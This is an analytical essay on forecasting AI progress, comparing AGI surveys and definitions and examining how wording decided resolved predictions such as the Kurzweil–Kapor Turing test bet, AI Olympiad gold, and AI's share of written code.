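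LEAP uses its own panel's judgment as the criterion for AGI. Members forecast the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the year in which this will happen if it does. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, with a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

It would be easy to quote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but that would be too early, because the date assumes that AGI arrives this century. The experts' quartiles were 2039 and 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the even-odds date is around 2057. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.)

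In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. It did not include forecasts of dates. In its best-known result, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The accompanying report acknowledges that AGI has no formal definition or agreed test. Two respondents who expect the same machines could therefore give opposite answers if one thinks AGI must learn from experience as people do and the other thinks it need only do most office work. The term "current approaches" is also vague, since people may disagree about whether a model that reasons at length is a scaled-up version of its predecessors or something new.

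Even the abbreviation HLMI has several meanings. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) used it for AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...", and the median forecast of the experts they surveyed was an even chance around 2040 to 2050. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses it for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work, and reports a median of 2030 from its forecasters. A chart that placed these forecasts next to AI Impacts' 2047 under one label would compare three different events, forecast by different people in different years.

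### Many questions on one day

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another, and made their last updates on 31 October 2022. One question avoided defining AGI by asking when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed. Another described "advanced AI" using four tests: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, questions from many fields, programming problems, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

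Rose Hadshar and the institute compared these forecasts with others, including Metaculus forecasts from the same day. The dates for the Bostrom question are interpolated between the tournament's probabilities for 2050 and 2100.

| Question | Forecasters | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus' "weakly general" AI | Metaculus users | 2028 |
| Metaculus' "general" AI | Metaculus users | 2040 |
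| Four tests | Tournament experts | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Tournament experts | About 2056 |
| Four tests | Superforecasters | 2060 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Superforecasters | About 2077 |

The dates span almost half a century. AI Impacts' survey that summer would extend the range to 2164.

Wording explains some of this. The stricter Metaculus question and the tournament's list share three tests. Metaculus also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, while the tournament required Atari skill instead. The robot was probably the harder requirement, so the tournament's question should have had the earlier date. But its superforecasters gave a date 20 years later than Metaculus users did, so the gap must come mostly from the two groups' different expectations of AI.

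The forecasts still differ widely. In June 2026 Metaculus' stricter question had a median of 2033, about a month after LEAP's experts said 2050. LEAP's definition requires no physical work, so the need for robots can't explain its later date. The requirement to beat top professionals in every office occupation may well explain it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that such gaps can arise because platforms need criteria that somebody can check, which narrows the target and probably makes their dates earlier.

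### Whether people answer the text

All these comparisons assume that people forecast the event defined in the question. They may instead see "AGI" and give a date for the machine they associate with the word.

In 2022, the forecast dates for the two Metaculus questions were 12 years apart. They would have been about the same if users had answered only from a general idea of AGI. Many users had evidently read the criteria, or at least noticed the word "weakly" in one question's title.

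A survey after the tournament gives stronger evidence on the other side. It asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as any scenario in which the world economy's output in some year is more than 15% above its previous annual record. It also asked, without mentioning AI, for the chance of such a year by 2100. The second answer should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

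| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 78 superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| 58 experts | 16% | 10% |
| 23 experts on AI | 15% | 5% |

All three medians differ in the wrong direction. The superforecasters' difference is tiny and could come from carelessness with small numbers. The experts' difference is harder to excuse. The most likely explanation is that many of them reacted to the phrase "transformative AI" and gave too little thought to the growth figure that defined it.

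Another apparent inconsistency in the same survey is much weaker evidence that forecasters strayed from the questions' wording. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, though those who took the survey had given a 21% chance in the tournament that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. These forecasts are compatible, because the survey defined AGI as a world where "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or an equally profound transformation, and someone could reasonably expect Bostrom to be satisfied decades before that. Only answers that the wording rules out can show that forecasters strayed from it.

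People who write about forecasts misread them too. In the summary of their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues correctly describe AI Impacts' HLMI as machines outperforming people at every task, but a later chapter gives the same survey Müller and Bostrom's wording about most professions. They also write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, which the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" excludes. Language models drafted most of the report and the researchers checked it, but the mistake remained. If people who study forecasts for a living read adoption into the definition, some of the 774 researchers who answered the question in a hurry probably did too.

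An early LEAP question asked members to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question was long and complicated, and that many members had probably misunderstood it and given the probability of each scenario instead. LEAP's report had also presented the answers as probabilities. The team corrected the wording but maintained that the major findings stood. LEAP's AGI question also has a smaller error, an inconsistent definition. A footnote to the 2026 results describes AGI as a system that "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", while the main text requires only 90th-percentile performance, but in every occupation.

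Researchers can look for misreadings in several ways. AI Impacts has test respondents think aloud while answering its questions, which led its staff to suspect that people were thinking about adoption. LEAP's members write out their reasons, which ran to more than 460,000 words in the first three surveys, and a reader could count how many mention the 90th percentile or the cost limit. A platform could also show half its forecasters a set of criteria under the title "AGI" and the other half the same criteria under a plain title. If the medians differed, the title would be affecting the forecasts.

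### Disagreeing about the world and about the word

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that asked conference attendees when AI could automate various shares of the tasks people are paid to do. The median forecasts gave an even chance of 90% of tasks in 25 years (2043) and 99% in 50 years (2068). Two people who both held these expectations would give dates for general intelligence 25 years apart if one's definition required 90% of tasks and the other's required 99%.

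Suppose Ana and Ben both accept those two medians, but Ana calls a system AGI when it can do 90% of paid tasks and Ben requires 99%. She forecasts AGI in 2043 and he forecasts it in 2068. No experiment could settle their argument, because they agree about what machines will be able to do and when. Carla shares Ana's definition but thinks everything will take twice as long. She also forecasts 2068, though she and Ben hold quite different views about the next twenty years.

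Asking all three about both thresholds would show this. Ana and Ben would give the same two dates, and Carla would give 2068 and 2118.

Both groups in the tournament answered the same two questions, so their forecasts show roughly how much of a gap comes from wording and how much from disagreement about AI. The experts' date for the four tests was 2046, and the superforecasters' date for Bostrom's verdict was about 2077, 31 years later. The experts' date for Bostrom's verdict was 2056, which attributes 10 years of the gap to wording and 21 to disagreement. Using the superforecasters' date for the four tests, 2060, attributes 17 years to wording and 14 to disagreement. Wording therefore accounts for between about a third and just over half of the gap. The estimate is crude because no more than 15 experts answered the Bostrom question and two of the dates are interpolations.

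People also disagree widely when they are given the same wording. Among the AI researchers who, in 2023, named a year for an even chance of HLMI, the 15th percentile was 7 years away and the 85th was 50. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) finds that about half the variation in its experts' forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between people. One LEAP question asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. That leaves far less room for private definitions than AGI does, yet a quarter of the experts gave it at least 81% and another quarter gave it 30% or less. They disagreed about what AI would be able to do, and evidence could show who was nearer the truth. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which concerns one of the seven problems, has since provided some of that evidence.

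Evidence has helped less with AGI dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* divided forecasters into those who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025, so their disagreement was evidently not about the next twelve months. It could have been about whether progress would continue, how quickly businesses would change, or what counts as human-level, and a year of accurate scores could not show which.

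Sarma and colleagues, like Narayanan, separate a capability's first appearance from its wide use and its effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. But they note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Agreeing on a definition would settle disagreements like the one between the computer scientist and the economist, but not these.

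## Past predictions whose outcome turned on the wording

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but several narrower predictions about AI have already reached their deadlines, and a famous one will in 2029. People who agreed about what the machines had done still argued over whether the predictions had come true. They disagreed because of vague wording, rules that measured the wrong thing, and evidence that nobody gathered, and the same problems threaten AGI questions.

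### A computer that passes the Turing test

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet that none would. Alan Turing's 1950 paper left out most of the details of the test, including who the judges should be, so the bet needed its own rules.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets them out. Each man chooses one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three people to compete with the computer. Each judge exchanges typed messages with all four candidates for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The computer has to do two things:

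1. It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

These rules are far more exact than "pass the Turing test", but they don't state how many of a session's three or more trials the computer must pass, so the committee will have to choose. If the judges cannot tell the computer from the people, its ranking is a matter of luck, and it will finish in the top two of four about half the time (slightly more, because ties count in its favour). With a 50% chance of passing each trial, it has an 88% chance of passing at least one of three, a 50% chance of passing at least two, and a 13% chance of passing all three.

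The best-known result so far comes from a much shorter test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), members of the public and undergraduates chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked which one was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of 254 games when its prompt told it to act as an introverted young person who uses slang. When the prompt only told it to convince the judge it was human, the figure was 36%. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

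Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with a 15-minute limit and a newer model, GPT-5, which judges picked as the human 59% of the time. The longer conversation doesn't seem to have exposed the model, though 15 minutes with two candidates is still far less than two hours with each. Judges also asked few hard questions in the five-minute games, making small talk in 61% of them and testing knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for making chatbots misbehave, and a committee's judges would have hours to do both. But people who knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. Jones and Bergen leave tests with experts, or lasting an hour or more, to future work.

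*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar test in Finnish, where judges might have expected a model to slip up. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model met the standard the researchers had set in advance, but 36 games are too few to rule out that judges are right about twice as often as they are wrong.

The bet remains open. Its stakes are $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), written after a chatbot called Eugene Goostman "passed" a different Turing test. Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and didn't claim victory. He expected a long period of dubious claims.

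Forecasters disagree about the bet, and the disagreement again seems to depend on wording. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass under the bet's rules before 2030 (Barnett 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). At the same time, their median date for an AI passing a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges was 10 May 2029, with an upper quartile in October 2033. Interpolating between those dates gives only about a 54% chance before 2030. Both tests are long and mostly or entirely typed, but the bet's committee may choose judges who know little about AI. On Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025, and it resolves "yes" only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces that Kurzweil has won.

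The main danger here is missing evidence. Traders on Manifold's "AGI When?" market, which also rests on a demanding Turing test, pointed out that nobody seemed to have scheduled one. One trader argued that no company will train an AI to lie as well as the bet requires, so Kurzweil should lose under its literal terms. That may be too pessimistic, since GPT-4.5 pretended to be human for five minutes when prompted to. The bet also guards against missing evidence better than the Metaculus questions do, because its rules provide for a final session in 2029, though someone will still have to supply a computer that will pretend to be human.

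### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In February 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the next few contests, provided it was built before that contest. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, and wrote a short procedure for identifying it.

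Their discussion began from the IMO Grand Challenge, a competition that computer scientists had proposed for AI systems. It required proofs that a computer could check, and an open-source system released before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called the second condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and his 16% estimate covered only the technical ability.

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* copied this exchange into its rules and was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025 traders noticed that the rules left unclear whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 paper, if its developer confirmed that it had never seen the problems. One trader thought it could, because the model would plainly have the ability. Another, who had bet 10,000 units of play money on "no", replied that such a model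 would not have been built before the contest. Christiano joined the discussion and said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold. They wrote proofs that a computer could check, but needed up to three days for some problems. In July 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think earned full marks on five of the six problems, writing in ordinary mathematical prose and finishing within the contest's time limit. Its 35 points matched the cutoff for gold. The Olympiad's own markers graded its answers, while OpenAI announced the same score for a model whose answers three former medallists had marked. Both models failed on problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's procedure.

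| Rule | Result at the 2025 contest |
|---|---|
| An AI built beforehand scores enough for gold | Yes |
| The same, with official marking | Yes for Google, no for OpenAI |
| An AI built beforehand solves the hardest problem | No |
| IMO Grand Challenge, with checkable proofs and prior open-source release | No |

AI Forecast Ledger records Yudkowsky's side as a hit. On whether AI would win Olympiad gold, Christiano's 8% gives a Brier score of 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% gives 0.71, so both did badly and Christiano did worse. On whether AI would solve the hardest problem, Christiano's 4% gives 0.002, which is nearly perfect. He had one opinion about how good AI would be at Olympiad mathematics, and it scored badly or well depending on whether the question asked about gold or about the hardest problem, which AI did not solve.

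The Grand Challenge shows how a precise rule can measure the wrong thing. A forecasting question that used its rule would have resolved "no" in 2025, and readers could easily have concluded that AI could not do the mathematics. The conditions were sensible, since checkable proofs avoid arguments about marking and early release prevents cheating. But companies seldom release their best models openly, so the outcome depended partly on their business plans.

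### Who writes the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the world was not far from AI writing 90% of the code. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said, according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months. The deadline for the 90% prediction was therefore September 2025.

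He didn't say which code counted. He was answering a question about jobs across the economy and didn't limit the claim to his own company, so the natural reading covers all programming. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later charitably read the claim as being about Anthropic in its post *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Redwood then had to choose which code to count. It settled on roughly the merged code, meaning code that employees add to shared programs, and left out scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

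Others have since measured AI's share of code in different ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts the lines of code the company merges. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* relies on developers' estimates of their own code at more than 500 organisations. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions on GitHub. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers widely used open-source software and counts only changes with an explicit label crediting AI.

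| Code counted | Date | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All useful code at Anthropic, with one-off scripts | October 2025 | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Merged code at 500 organisations | Early 2026 | About 30% | DX |
| Python functions by US developers | Published 2026 | 29% | Daniotti and colleagues |
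| Labelled changes to critical packages | July 2026 | 5% | *A year of AI disclosure* |

The last figure is a minimum, because many people who use AI don't label the result. It also gives a one-line change the same weight as a ten-thousand-line change. The figures for Anthropic depend heavily on whether scripts are counted. If AI writes half of the merged lines, and every merged line comes with four lines of AI-written script that nobody keeps, AI's share of all the lines written is (0.5 + 4)/5, or 90%.

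Amodei gave different answers. In September 2025 he put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%". A little later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research notes that journalists reported the first answer to Benioff and missed the second.

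AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed. When The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot about it six months after it was made, the chatbot gave it an F, though a chatbot's summary of industry surveys is poor evidence. The prediction does seem to have missed its original deadline. The share was far below 90% on the natural reading and about half on the charitable one. Only the broadest count, at a single company, comes close to 90%.

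A year later, the prediction looked better to some people. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. In March, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) said AI might well have generated 90% of the lines of code written that day. Its author had saved the prediction a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it. Anthropic's 80% figure from May probably also understates AI's part, since automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

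The prediction's vague wording affects its score. Redwood read "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance by the sixth month. That earns a Brier score of 0.42 if the answer is no and 0.12 if it is yes, which depends on whether the scripts count. Clearer wording would not have fixed everything, because the share of lines AI writes is a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of their code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

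### The radiologists who kept their jobs

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, predicted in 2016 that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", and said people should therefore stop training as radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger turned this into a rule about employment, under which the prediction would count as correct if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021 and as wrong if their numbers kept growing.

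The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and researchers expect a shortage to persist for decades. The Ledger marked the prediction as missed. Two AI models checked the verdict without seeing each other's answers and agreed with it.

Their agreement doesn't settle much, since they were presumably applying the same rule. Hinton's sentence was about how well machines would read scans, and the rule was about how many radiologists would have jobs. Those jobs could remain even if machines read scans well, because hospitals might order more scans once reading them is cheaper, or the law might still require a doctor's signature. The headcount does show that his advice to students was bad. By 2021, programs had matched radiologists in some studies of single tasks, such as finding cancer in mammograms, but none could do the whole job. A fair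 grader would probably still say no to Hinton's prediction for that reason, which is different from the one the Ledger gives.

### A revenue forecast with a doubtful starting point

In December 2024 Cotra answered the forecasting group Sage's survey of eleven questions about AI in 2025. She forecast that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 (that month's revenue multiplied by twelve) would be $17 billion. Sage resolved the question at $30.5 billion, and she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had "completely bombed" it.

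She first suspected she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. When a company is growing fast, its revenue for the year is much lower than its annualized rate at the end of the year. If monthly revenue climbs steadily from an annual rate of $6.4 billion to $30.5 billion, the year's revenue is only about $16.5 billion.

Then she remembered that she had probably made the forecast by multiplying Sage's figure for the end of 2024, about $4.5 billion, by the growth she expected, a factor of about 3.8. A friend who looked into Sage's figure thought the true one was nearer $6.4 billion. Multiplying that by 3.8 gives roughly $24 billion, which would have been 21% too low instead of 44%. Measured as a ratio, which suits growth, about three-fifths of her error came from the starting figure.

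The question was clearly worded and asked about something people care about, but the evidence for resolving it was weak. The companies were private, so the resolvers relied on press reports, whose errors can be as large as the gap between forecasters' predictions for a year. If the 2024 figure was too low, the 2025 figure might also be wrong. Question writers can reduce the problem by naming the source that will settle the answer and taking the starting figure from the same source, so that the errors may be in the same direction.

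### Questions that caused no trouble

Five of the questions in the same survey asked for the best AI scores on named benchmarks. Cotra accepted those answers without complaint, although she had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath. The best FrontierMath score jumped from about 2% to 24% with a model that OpenAI announced a week after she submitted her forecast.

Even these questions had small defects. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, added a harder fourth tier in the summer of 2025, so "the FrontierMath score" could then mean two things. The survey predated the new tier, and everyone understood the score to mean the one on the original three. On another benchmark, Anthropic had run only 39 of the 40 tasks, and its model solved 32. The score was between 80% and 82.5%, depending on what one assumes about the missing task.

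Nobody had reason to dispute the 2.5-point uncertainty, because the question asked for a number. An uncertainty of that size barely affects a forecaster's score unless a yes-or-no threshold falls inside it. It also helped that the tests already existed and that companies had their own reasons to run them and publish the results. The Olympiad has the same advantage, since it takes place every July whether or not anyone is forecasting the results, with new problems and a cutoff that the organisers set.

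An older bet contains conditions that are easy to settle and conditions that are hard to settle. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one event on a list would happen by 1 January 2026. The terms appear in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. One event was AI scoring above 80% on every task in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Anyone can check this against published results. Another was a "credible estimate" that a company had trained one model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion at the cloud prices of the day. To settle this, someone must estimate what a company did in private, and both sides must agree that the estimate is credible.

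### How often AI questions go wrong

Platforms don't seem to publish annulment or dispute rates by subject, so any comparison is rough. Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions overall, according to an estimate used by Bosse and colleagues. In Sage's survey, none of the eleven AI questions was annulled and one (9%) had a disputed figure, but with so few questions the true dispute rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 40%.

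AI Forecast Ledger has a much higher rate of predictions whose outcome depended on the wording. It had settled five of its eleven predictions by September 2026, and the verdicts on at least two, about radiologists and code, depend on what the grader chose to count. The verdict on a third, about the Olympiad medal, would have been the opposite under the Grand Challenge's rules. However, the Ledger collects the "loudest public predictions", which nobody drafted as questions, so its rate is probably well above a forecasting platform's.

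A reasonable guess is that AI questions about a named measurement fail about as often as other questions, perhaps 5 to 10% of the time, and that questions using words like "AGI" or "human-level" run into disputes several times as often. The guess about disputes rests on a handful of cases, including the orphaned Manifold markets. Some question writers now plan for disputes. Under its rules, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, about the Kurzweil–Kapor test, may resolve by the moderators' consensus, or not at all, if the result is ambiguous.

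Annulment rates would also understate the problem, because a platform can annul a question only once someone tries to resolve it, and many AGI questions close decades from now. The weak Metaculus question can stay open until 2200, and while it is open, its doubtful conditions count as neither an annulment nor a dispute.
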